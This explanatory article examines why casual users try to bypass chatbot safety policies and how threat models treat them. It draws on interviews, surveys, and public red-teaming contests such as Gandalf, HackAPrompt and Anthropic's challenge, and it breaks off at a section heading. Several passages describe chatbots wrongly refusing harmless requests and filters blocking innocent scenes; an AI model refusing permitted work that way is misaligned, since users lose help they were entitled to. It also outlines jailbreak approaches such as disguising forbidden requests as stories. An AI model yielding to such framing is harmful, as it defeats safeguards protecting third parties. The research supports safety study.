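# Casual users who bypass AI safety policies: their motives and their place in threat models

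## What it means to bypass an AI safety policy, and who counts as a casual user

An AI safety policy is a set of rules on what an AI system may not produce or help with. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude enforce these rules partly by training the language model that writes the replies, and partly by putting filters and checks around it. A few of the users who try to get past the rules want to hurt or defraud somebody. Many others are casual users, who have no such plan but are curious or bored, like the challenge, or were refused help with something they were doing. People who work on AI security disagree about how much attention casual users deserve.

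### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Refusals start from a written policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who uses Claude, prohibits weapons development, fraud, malicious software and sexually explicit content, among many other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, prohibits many of the same things. Anthropic also bars users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails without prior authorisation, and OpenAI bars "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Neither company makes an exception for curiosity, so a casual user who succeeds has broken the rules whatever their motive and can lose their account.

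Not every limit on a chatbot is a safety rule. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, the model follows instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a restricted answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which any user can change by asking. Help with making a bomb falls under a hard rule. Politeness is a default, so a user who asks for a round of insults for fun should generally get one. Some of the funny screenshots that people post as triumphs over a chatbot's rules probably show only a changed default.

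Developers train models to follow the policy. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes two ways of doing this. In the older one, refusal training, the model learns to judge the prompt and then either comply in full or decline. This works for plainly harmful requests but badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Somebody who asks how much energy it takes to set off a firework may be planning a Fourth of July display or building a bomb. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI moved to a method that focuses on the answer instead of the request. Training penalises answers that violate the policy, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards other answers for being helpful. A model trained this way will often give general guidance but withhold the dangerous detail, which makes it harder to say when somebody has "got past" a refusal.

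Trained models still make mistakes, so companies add classifiers, separate models that flag or block prompts or answers that seem to break the policy. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each detecting one kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the main model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

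Computing costs and false positives (harmless requests or users that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags) limit how thorough these checks can be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built with both limits in mind, to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses very little compute looks at every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a set of classifiers that uses more compute and makes the decision. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At that lower rate, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would still flag 50,000 of them daily, and a flag doesn't show whether the person was joking.

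The last layer works after the fact. Anthropic's staff use automated summaries of conversations to find patterns that no single message would show, and they look for signs such as a sudden spike in an account's activity. They can then warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. OpenAI does something similar for GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, and is stricter with accounts it judges higher-risk. The trained layer has also become much tougher. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

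All of this works on text and on account behaviour. As OpenAI concedes, the model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

### Jailbreaks and their precedents

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safety policy forbids. Very roughly, the user makes a forbidden request look like something else, such as a scene in a story. A jailbreak may work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on a majority of the test questions in one domain. The difference matters because someone working on a serious weapons project would have a long series of questions, and with only single-question jailbreaks they would need a new one for each.

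By late 2025, testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort required varied widely. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading model, using a publicly known weakness. Another model, released six months later, took over seven hours and a newly invented attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Both times are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Safeguards against other forbidden requests often fail much sooner, and the testers found some requests that a model answered with no jailbreak at all.

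A jailbreak that gets a model to answer can also make its answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreak methods on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, the model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one method and to 49% under the other. That drop matters to someone who needs the chemistry to be right, but not to someone who just wants a screenshot.

People treated computers this way long before chatbots existed. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a program that spread by itself through a loophole in the mail software of Unix machines and brought down the early internet. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) gives his reason as "simply to see if it could be done". Early iPhone owners "jailbroke" their phones, removing Apple's restrictions so they could change the background image or install pirated software. Apple's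 updates closed the holes, and the owners found new ones. For many people, cracking the copy protection on games was a similar back-and-forth, done as a hobby and not for money. Innocent-sounding motives could lead to very different amounts of harm. Changing a phone's wallpaper hurts nobody, but the Morris worm did damage on a scale that few criminals of the time could have matched.

Chatbots changed how much skill it takes to bypass a system's restrictions. Removing a phone's restrictions took specialised knowledge, and bypasses that took little knowledge, such as getting an email past a spam filter, had low stakes. A language model takes ordinary sentences as input. Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 people who attack language models, argue that computer hacking had never before been possible through natural language, with no particular knowledge of computing. The results are also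 in plain language, so anyone who can read can tell whether an attempt worked. One interviewee had friends and family try it as a kind of party game. Inie and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues of 92 users, in which people without computing training or expertise in language models jailbroke them effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

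Those interviews date from the winter of 2022–23, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and AISI's seven hours of expert work show that the claim now needs qualifying. Anyone can still try, but someone without special skill will usually fail on the best-defended topics of the best-defended systems.

### Intent, skill and persistence

A casual user is a person without professional expertise or a harmful plan who tries to bypass a safety policy for enjoyment, curiosity, challenge or convenience. This definition combines three properties, each of which can change while the others stay the same.

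Intent is what the person means to do with the output. Casual users often have no plans for it and only want to get the model to produce it. They then share the text in a group chat or discard it.

A patient amateur can learn to get past safeguards, but using the forbidden output takes separate knowledge, such as laboratory experience. Casual users may acquire a fair amount of skill at bypassing safeguards. The job titles that Inie and colleagues list for their interviewees range from distinguished engineer to inventory work at a weed farm. Casual users mostly lack the knowledge needed to use forbidden output, and those who have it don't want to apply it.

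Persistence, the loosest of the three, is how long someone keeps trying and how often they come back. Most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. In Grosse and Ebert's (2025) survey of regular chatbot users in Britain, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, about as many respondents had tried once to get something the model had refused as had tried several times. A hobbyist who spends every evening on it is unusually persistent but still a casual user.

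The people most similar to casual users differ from them in one or two of these properties. A red teamer, whom a developer pays to attack a model before release, may get the same outputs as a casual user, but has professional expertise and permission, and reports the weakness so that somebody can fix it. Anthropic also lets security and life-science professionals apply for access with adjusted safeguards, so that they need not bypass anything. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages has a harmful plan and a reason to persist, because the fraudster loses income when the jailbreak stops working.

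A novice with a harmful plan is hard to classify. Someone with no training in chemistry who wants to poison a relative might copy a jailbreak from a forum, and a bored student might copy the same jailbreak and type the same question. The two are equally skilled and may be equally persistent. They differ only in what they plan to do, which the safeguards cannot detect.

Some users rephrase a harmless request that the chatbot wrongly refused. One of Grosse and Ebert's respondents insisted that the model "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Rephrasing in such a case gets round a faulty safeguard without breaking the policy. Under Anthropic's own rules, running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Grosse and Ebert use the word jailbreaking for any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits, which includes these users. That definition is reasonable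 for a survey of behaviour but too broad for counting people who bypass safety policies. Some cases will stay unclear under any definition. Another respondent was writing a book with AI help and had trouble with a gory scene. Whether that writer broke a rule or was hindered by a clumsy one depends on how the company limits graphic violence.

The boundaries between casual users and other groups are also unclear, and "casual" describes what a person is doing on a given occasion better than it describes the person. One of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed hoped that the activity would lead to a job, which would turn a hobbyist into a professional. Someone who extracts usable material out of curiosity may later, in debt or in a rage, think of a harmful use for it. An employee who experiments with the company chatbot for fun may come across payroll data, a risk that Grosse and Ebert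 raise. People also have reason to describe their motives favorably, and Inie and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were unlikely to confess to anything illegal.

### The parts of a threat model

Security specialists organise questions like these with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and which defences apply. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) defines a threat model by the weaknesses testers look for in a model and the actions and information available to an adversary.

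In the fraud example, the *actor* is a small criminal group whose *intent* is to take money from strangers. Its *capability* is modest, since the members can send messages in bulk but write poor English. The *opportunity* is an ordinary chatbot account, which anyone can open. An analyst uses these to estimate the *likelihood* that the group will try and succeed, and the *harm*, in savings lost, if it does. The *defence* is anything that interrupts the fraud, such as refusal training, a fraud classifier, an account ban, or a bank that holds suspicious transfers.

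Verma and colleagues focus mostly on opportunity and sort attacks by the access each one needs. They expect tampering with a model's training data to come from insiders or states, because it requires deep access. They note that anyone can type into a chat window, which requires no such access. A scheme like theirs includes casual users in "anyone" but doesn't treat them as a separate group.

The other parts of the scheme are harder to fill in for casual users. Suppose the actor is a bored student whose intent is to see whether the chatbot can be talked into breaking its rules. There is no obvious harm to list. Analysts usually look for somebody who wants to do damage and then ask whether they can, so they will exclude the student, and everyone like the student, at the first step. For one person that is surely right. But likelihood and harm have to be added up over the whole group, and a very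 small chance of harm from each of a very large number of people can add up to nearly nothing or to quite a lot, which the scheme doesn't help an analyst determine.

It also tends to miss harm that nobody intended. Inie and colleagues found that their interviewees drew two distinctions missing from earlier catalogues of harm: whether the user is trying to produce something harmful, and whether the output affects the user or somebody else. A rude answer in a private chat matters little because only the person who provoked it will see it. The same trick used on a chatbot that posts to social media insults a third party, though the user may only have wanted a laugh. The Morris worm would also count as unintended harm to other people.

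There are three main views on how to respond to casual bypassing. The first is that it is mostly exploration and gives developers useful testing. The second is that casual users are a threat because there are so many of them. The third is that a threat model should centre on the few people who could do severe harm and give casual users a minor place, if any.

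## Why casual users do it: what interviews and surveys found

All three views depend partly on what casual users want. Someone who only wants to see the safeguards fail will stop once they do, while someone who needs the answer may keep trying or look for it elsewhere. Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies. Inie and colleagues interviewed prominent enthusiasts at length, and Grosse and Ebert asked a cross-section of British chatbot users a few short questions. Both studies found fun and curiosity among the motives, but in the survey, wanting the refused information was just as common.

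### The enthusiasts

Inie and colleagues began interviewing in December 2022, when the activity had no agreed name. Their interviewees' suggestions included "prompt engineering", "gaming" and "alchemy". The researchers used grounded theory, starting without a hypothesis and building their categories from what people told them. They first contacted the people posting most about attacking language models on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each interviewee who else they should talk to. They stopped at 28 people, when new interviews were adding little, and tagged more than 2,000 passages in almost 27 hours of recordings. Early on, they invited one of the interviewees to help with the analysis, which added inside knowledge but also moved the study closer to the community's view of itself.

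This method can show which motives exist but not how common they are. Inie and colleagues acknowledge this and mostly avoid giving numbers. They use "most" to mean more than 14 of the 28 interviewees. The group was also far from typical. Eight had doctorates, 24 were men, and some attacked models for a living. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

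The paper sorts motives into intrinsic (interest in or enjoyment of the activity itself) and extrinsic (something the activity brings, such as money). Most interviewees had mainly intrinsic motives and attacked models in their own time.

Users often started out curious about whether the model would do a certain thing, then spent a long session on trial and error. One interviewee described getting "trapped for an hour or two" by something they hadn't really meant to try. Most did it for fun, and failing could be as enjoyable as succeeding. One interviewee wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, a Marvel superhero, but never got it. They settled for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their feelings, and found that funnier.

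Many interviewees were also worried about the technology. One wanted to challenge the idea that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had his models under control, by showing how quickly they broke down against a clever opponent. Inie and colleagues count concern as an intrinsic motive, which is slightly odd, because a person who breaks a model as a warning wants the warning to have an effect. Several interviewees doubted that offensive output mattered much. Most of the harms that worried them were outside the headlines, such as misinformation, automated hacking, and how easily an outsider could get into any system that takes instructions in plain language.

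The extrinsic motives were work and social recognition. A researcher in language processing felt they had to understand the new models quickly to stay employable. Another interviewee had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and 100,000 people saw the result on Twitter. That request broke no rules, and for people like this, jailbreaking seems to have been part of a wider hobby of making chatbots do surprising things.

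In the paper's terms, goals are the concrete things a person tries to achieve. Some interviewees played games with a fixed target, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead, recommend cannibalism or turn the world into paper clips. The target didn't have to be useful, as long as it was something the model ought to resist. Others wanted content to post. One, who used to do improvised comedy, thought of prompting, publishing and replying to comments as play. Many, both hobbyists and professionals, wanted to find risks such as leaked passwords, stereotypes, slurs or invented facts. For the professionals, success meant finding ways the model failed, while the hobbyists often just wanted it to obey.

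Inie and colleagues call the person who writes the prompt the "actor" and the person affected the "subject". They avoid the word "victim" because someone who asks for tax evasion methods and gets them is affected but not wronged. The user's aim and the person affected combine to make four cases, and the interviewees described examples of each.

| | The output affects the user | The output affects other people |
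|---|---|---|
| **The user sought harmful output** | Drug recipes, tax evasion methods, cheating at homework | Phone scams, spam, automated hacking |
| **The user did not seek it** | A counselling bot that suggested suicide, invented facts that the user relies on | Bias against some groups of people |

Casual users belong mostly in the top left cell, where the interviewees tended to see harm as less serious. But output stays in that cell only while the user keeps it private, and the interviewees liked to share. One of them explained an attack on a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and the listeners then used it to make the site display pictures of beheadings.

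None of the interviewees expressed any wish to do harm, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Inie and colleagues defined the activity as non-malicious and looked for interviewees among people who posted their jailbreaks openly, which a fraudster would have good reason to avoid doing.

### Playing against the refusal

First-hand accounts from the same period describe in more detail what made this fun. *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022), a blog post published less than a week after ChatGPT's release, describes a game in which the player asks ChatGPT outright for ideas for crimes, is refused, and then has to persuade it to answer. The rules require the blunt request because it makes the model more likely to refuse for the rest of the conversation, which makes the game harder. Willison found the game "gloriously entertaining" and also recommended it as a way to learn how the models behave.

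This is a game only because the chatbot refuses, and Willison credited OpenAI's safety work for that. A chatbot that provided the list immediately would not interest a player with this motive. Somewhat stronger safeguards would probably make the game better, until they became so strong that hardly anybody won.

A few months later, in the *Inverse* magazine article *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, Pero interviewed a 16-year-old in India who had written several working jailbreaks. "It's just fun," he said. When Pero pressed him about bombs, he thought it was all right to ask out of curiosity, but he trailed off when he mentioned people who might build one.

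A Reddit user who goes by SessionGloomy called jailbreaking "almost like a hobby" and gave two further reasons for doing it. He wanted to join the small group of people known for writing a famous series of jailbreaks, and he saw jailbreaking as a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI". Altman, whom Pero quotes from a podcast, thought people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over it. He expected the need to shrink as the company did so. More control might well satisfy users who resent the rules, but it would not satisfy those who jailbreak for the challenge of getting around them.

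### What ordinary users reported

Grosse and Ebert recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of them completed the main survey. The researchers excluded 137 people who failed a quality check, rushed through the questions or turned out not to use chatbots. That left 906 people, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT.

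The questionnaire never used the word "jailbreak", since people may do it without knowing the term. It first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to give an answer or do a task. To this, 483 people said never, 186 said once and 165 said several times. It then asked the 351 who had met a refusal whether they had ever tried to get the output anyway, and 231 said they had.

Grosse and Ebert give this result both as "a fourth" and as 28%. The two figures have different denominators, since 231 is 25.5% of the 906 people in the sample and 27.7% of the 834 answers to the refusal question. The share among people who had met a refusal may be more telling. Of the 351 people who had noticed a chatbot refusing them, 231 (66%) tried to get around it at least once. Most of those who had never tried had never met a refusal, so the number of people who attempt a bypass must depend a good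 deal on how often chatbots refuse.

Respondents could tick more than one motive, and 129 ticked exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 ticked entertainment and 120 ticked obtaining information. Sixty-five people ticked two motives and 38 ticked all three. (The paper also says that 191 people had a single motive, which would bring the total to 294. The numbers fit if 126 people had one motive and 191 had one or two.) So about 110 people, just under half of those who tried, ticked only entertainment, exploration or both. Just over half wanted information, either alone or along with other motives.

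Men were twice as likely as women to have tried to bypass safety policies (168 of 520 men, or 32%, compared with 60 of 380 women, or 16%). People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots had also tried more often, as had very new and very long-standing users. Age made no clear difference. Among the reasons for trying, men ticked information least often and women ticked entertainment least often, but those differences were small enough to be chance.

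Grosse and Ebert then put such characteristics into a regression, a statistical model that estimates how well several of them together predict a behaviour. It failed to predict who had tried (p = 0.3, well above the 0.05 threshold for significance). They suggest that some characteristics overlapped too much, such as skill with chatbots and skill with technology in general, or that the questionnaire did not cover what matters. The result is still strange, because in a sample this large, a gap between 32% of men and 16% of women would normally show up in such a model. It is therefore poor evidence that gender is irrelevant. Even if the gap is real, it would do little to help identify individuals, because about two-thirds of the men had not tried.

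### How far to trust the answers

The two studies differ most on people who bypassed safeguards because they wanted the answer, probably in large part because the studies found their participants differently. Inie and colleagues looked for people who posted about attacking models. Someone who rewords a question about medicine doses and gets a reply has nothing to post about, but can still be included in a survey.

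Timing may matter too. *Why do people use ChatGPT?* (Skjuve, Brandtzaeg and Følstad, 2024) surveyed 197 early users in January 2023, during the same weeks as some of the interviews, about why they used ChatGPT at all. Productivity was the most common reason, at 55%, but 51% mentioned novelty and 20% mentioned fun. If half of ordinary users were there out of curiosity, the enthusiasts' curiosity was partly due to ChatGPT being new. By mid-2024 a chatbot was a familiar tool, and a refusal was more likely to interrupt a task. The two studies differ in both date and participants, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed.

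Men may try to bypass refusals more than women do because they play with chatbots more, but the evidence is mixed. Among Grosse and Ebert's respondents, many more men than women used chatbots in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment. Skjuve and colleagues' early survey, however, found no difference between men and women in how often they mentioned novelty or fun.

The survey offered only entertainment, information, exploration and "other" as motives. Exploration, the most popular answer, was added only because people who tested a draft of the questionnaire asked for it. The list did not include concern about harm, showing off or protest, and only two people added a reason of their own. The missing motives may be rare among ordinary users, but people filling in a five-minute survey for 75 pence tend to choose from the options they are given.

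A larger problem is that the key question, about output the chatbot "intentionally refused to at first", also counts people the chatbot wrongly refused. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turned to chatbots for mental-health support, describes users who felt insulted and even watched when a model mistook their question for a dangerous one. Some wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. The 231 may also include some people who never met a safety rule, since 47 respondents said they had recognised the refusal by an error message, which can have many causes. Both problems inflate the number of information seekers more than the other groups, because people who set out to explore boundaries or amuse themselves presumably knew there was a boundary.

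A patient asking about a medicine, a novelist checking a detail and a would-be poisoner could all truthfully tick "to obtain desired information", so that answer doesn't rule out bad intentions. People may also have wanted to make themselves look good. Grosse and Ebert kept the survey anonymous to reduce this, but someone who had tried to get a chatbot to write something obscene might still prefer to call it "exploring capabilities". Their results make it likely that most ordinary bypassing is harmless in intent, but they can't be used to estimate how much of it isn't.

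### Users who want the story to go on

Newer research on role-play and companion apps adds a motive that neither study lists. Some users want to keep filters from interrupting a scene. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, where people chat with characters that other users have written, such as anime heroes and mafia bosses. Some complained that characters turned sexual without any encouragement, but far more complaints were about filters that cut replies off halfway or broke up a scene at its climax. Some users asked for ways round the filter, and others offered methods they had tried. Those who posted their successes drew admiring comments such as "Wow that is amazing, how did you get it past the filter?"

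People like this want to continue a story they were in the middle of, and have little interest in the model's limits. The social credit that Inie and colleagues found among AI enthusiasts also appears in this rather different group. The posts don't establish how many users try to bypass the safety policies. Very heavy users are also probably overrepresented, because Kieserman and colleagues deliberately collected 830 posts about what users called addiction to the app.

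Teenagers on the same app had a related complaint. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) examined 148 posts from Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord, all by users who gave their age as under 18. Among other things, it found "boundary-testing play", in which teenagers insulted characters, tried to make them swear, and acted out kidnappings and shootings. One was annoyed that villains "suddenly have morals" and refuse to murder anyone. Others ran into filters that blocked a dragon attacking a village or a slapstick punch, although such scenes were common in the games and cartoons they liked.

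Blake and colleagues compare this to the way players torment their characters in *The Sims*. They see it as a normal part of growing up, though they don't claim that all of it is harmless. An older user, looking back on torture scenes written as a child, insisted that "I only did it for fun, and it meant nothing". Few of the quoted posts are about bypassing filters. The teenagers mostly asked the company to loosen them, which is unsurprising because many of the posts came from channels for feedback and feature requests. The study is therefore good evidence of why someone might want to get round a filter, but weak evidence of how often anyone tries.

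Role-play users also want companionship and romance, so they have more than sexual content to lose when a filter tightens. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of under 8% of the posts about relationships with a bot. Companionship and romance each had about six times as many. The true share of sexual use could be a good deal higher, because some of these communities ban explicit material and people may keep quiet about sex in public.

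When that happens, some people break a rule without having changed what they do. *Technically Love* (2026), on Reddit discussions of romance with AI, quotes a user who had had sex with an AI partner the month before and now "could not even kiss her neck". Other users leave. One user in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) was frustrated by Character.AI's filter and looked for chatbots without one. Counts of bypass attempts never include people who do this, though they end up with the same output.

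*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examined comments by users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and found both play and frustration. Some users treated the restrictions as puzzles and shared wordings that got past the filter. Others complained that the filter had blocked an innocent video, or had allowed something one day and blocked it the next. Many of the complaints were about unclear rules and the lack of any appeal, not about having rules.

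Motives also vary within one person. A 14-year-old in the study by Blake and colleagues used characters for role-play, for venting and sometimes to create "chaos". In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people chatted with a human-like bot called Day. Technical curiosity drove seven of the 22 participants, and one of those seven tested the bot's limits systematically. Another participant trolled it while drunk, and several were bored. The experiment was not about safety rules, but it suggests that the same user may be curious at one time and disruptive at another.

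The table below sorts the motives by what would satisfy the user. It leaves out paid work, since professionals are not casual users. The last column is inferred, because none of these studies tracked when people gave up.

| Motive | What the user wants | Where it appears | What would probably end the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | To see what the model will do | Interviews, survey | Finding out, even if the model holds firm |
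| Fun and challenge | To beat the refusal | Interviews, survey, Willison | Winning, or getting bored |
| Information | A usable answer | Survey | Getting the answer, from the chatbot or elsewhere |
| An unbroken story | The scene to continue | Character.AI users | A looser filter, or a different app |
| Social credit | An audience | Interviews, SessionGloomy, Character.AI users | Nobody paying attention |
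| Concern or protest | To show that safeguards are too weak or too strict | Interviews, SessionGloomy | A change by the company |

### Is it the prohibition itself?

No published study appears to have tested the popular explanation that people try to bypass a chatbot's rules because they want what they can't have. The explanation resembles reactance, a psychological theory that describes an urge to win back a restricted freedom. Applied to chatbots, reactance would predict that a refusal makes the refused output more attractive. Theories of intrinsic motivation also appear to be untested on these users. Inie and colleagues used the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motives to sort their interviewees' accounts, but they did not test it.

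Two recent studies come close. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) measured reactance to how a chatbot gave feedback on people's decisions, not to refusals. Participants felt less anger and less threat to their freedom when the feedback was polite than when it was given in other styles, but they also described being bored by it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examines whether repeated refusals bother people more if they have a strong need for definite answers. It also cites earlier work in which users responded better to refusals that came with an explanation, though they liked getting an answer most. But the study itself measures satisfaction, and dissatisfied users may simply leave rather than try to get around the refusal.

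Researchers could test directly whether refusals provoke people to try again. They could have a chatbot refuse the same harmless request in several ways, assign the versions at random, and count how many people in each group retry. Without such a test, it is unclear why two-thirds of the refused users in Grosse and Ebert's study pushed back. The refusal may have provoked them, or they may just have still wanted what they had asked for.

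## The view that casual bypassing is mostly exploration and useful testing

Some people think developers should see most casual bypassing as users finding out what a new tool can do, and should make use of the weaknesses those users discover. "Attack" may be the wrong word for bypassing if two-thirds of the people a chatbot refuses try again, and the reasons they give are mostly curiosity, fun and wanting the answer. Some who hold this view also think that chatbots refuse too much, and that much of the bypassing would stop if they refused less.

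### "Exploring a new technology"

Grosse and Ebert ask whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases more accurately than "jailbreaking". An attack normally has a victim, and the obvious response is to block the attack. But if someone talks a chatbot into swearing at them in a private chat, a stricter filter wouldn't protect anyone, because nobody was harmed.

The label matters once a developer has to choose a defence. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a threat model with attackers and ordinary users as two separate groups. The developer looks for the defence D with the highest value of

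V(D) = (1 − λ) × Q(D) + λ × R(D)

Q is security, for instance the share of attackers who never succeed. R is usefulness, for instance the share of ordinary users who finish a session without a block. The developer sets λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much usefulness matters. A bored student trying to get a rude poem could be counted as an attacker, in which case blocking the poem raises Q, or as a user, in which case it lowers R. The basic model gives every successful attack the same severity, so a rude poem counts as much as a nerve agent recipe, although Pfister and colleagues note that a developer could weight them differently.

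Grosse and Ebert's survey only partly supports the new label. Just over half of the people who had tried to get round a refusal wanted information, and "exploring" is a poor description of rewording a medical question until the chatbot answers it. Where a chatbot has access to client or staff records, an employee who is only curious can still expose them. Grosse and Ebert want guardrails there that can withstand large numbers of attempts, and they suggest that some companies should perhaps not use a chatbot in that setting at all.

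### Turning play into test data

Since May 2023, the security company Lakera has run a public game called Gandalf, in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password it has been given. Each level adds a stronger defence. By 2025, more than a million players had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Entering the correct password opens the next level and shows Lakera that the player's attack worked. Ordinary chat logs have no such marker, so somebody has to read the reply and judge whether it was harmful.

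In autumn 2024 Lakera ran a version of the game as an experiment, randomly assigning models, tasks and the order of some defences. Lakera collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 people. The hardest level combined all the defences, and 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who attempted it succeeded, depending on the task.

Pfister and colleagues then compared three defences by sending each one the last prompt from every session. Only 14.5% of these prompts were blocked by all three. Each defence caught attacks that the others missed, which is a good reason to combine them. The researchers also found that ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every check on single messages.

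That rule would also shut out some harmless users, particularly those whose questions look suspicious. It would end an explorer's session after three flagged tries, even though the play of some 15,000 people helped make the case for it. Other defences had drawbacks that were harder to notice. When the researchers gave the model long instructions about protecting the password, its answers to harmless questions became shorter, even when it refused nothing.

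*HackAPrompt*, a 2023 competition, drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges, which were based on real applications such as a translation bot. Contestants had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers had followed best practice and thought their defences were robust, but contestants beat nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody beat the tenth, which accepted only emojis. The competition collected more than 600,000 prompts for $37,500 in prizes, or about six cents a prompt. From these prompts, the organisers catalogued 29 techniques, at least one of them new, and concluded that defences made only of instructions to the model do not work.

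Both projects could be open to anyone because they used harmless targets. They show how easily people can override a model's instructions, but not whether an amateur could get accurate help with something dangerous.

HackAPrompt also gives some evidence that prizes change which models people attack. ChatGPT and a third model, Flan, received 90% of the prompts on the practice page, although the organisers had expected most contestants to attack GPT-3, which was the default and easier to beat than ChatGPT. The organisers had offered double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for Flan. This effect is useful to a developer who wants people to test a particular system, but it also makes a contest a poor guide to what the same people would attack without prizes.

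### Anthropic's open challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. The challenge used eight real forbidden questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each reply with an answer from a model without safeguards to decide whether the reply had enough detail to pass.

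Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. (A chart in the same post shows 339 as the number who passed the first question, so more people may have tried.) Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or roughly $15 per hour worked by all participants.

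Anthropic had earlier run a private bug bounty, which offered invited testers up to $15,000 for reporting weaknesses. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The invited testers and the public had different tasks, so the results don't show that an open crowd does better. The invited testers had to get answers to ten questions from a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic had reworked the system by the time of the public challenge, so the public probably faced a less strict version. Public participants could also use the grader to check at once whether a reply was good enough, which somebody planning to make a weapon could not do.

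The participants were not typical casual users. They spent about 11 hours each on average, while most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed spent at most an afternoon on an attempt. Valen Tagliabue, the first person to pass all eight levels, had also been among the winners of HackAPrompt. Skill also seems to be very uneven. According to HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, about a third of the more than 200 players in another contest solved everything, and many solved very little. Developers therefore seem to benefit mostly from a small number of keen people in the crowd. Open entry is still a good way to find them, because nobody knows beforehand who they are.

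Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, and all four successes came after that. The money may have attracted stronger players or kept people going, or the problem may just have taken six days to solve. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the community's "curiosity, creativity" and persistence. HackerOne helped run the challenge and earns its money from such programmes, so it has an interest in that explanation.

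All these numbers come from people who had agreed to have their attempts studied. In everyday use, a person who gets a funny reply out of a chatbot has little reason to report it, and the developer learns of it only if its monitoring picks up the conversation. Some enthusiasts post their results publicly, which alerts the developer but also everyone else at the same time. In June 2026, a well-known enthusiast called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and posted screenshots and what they said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

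Schulhoff and colleagues published their contestants' prompts too, without first giving companies a period of private access. They argued that many jailbreaks were already online and that the collection would help defenders more than attackers.

### The programmes of 2026

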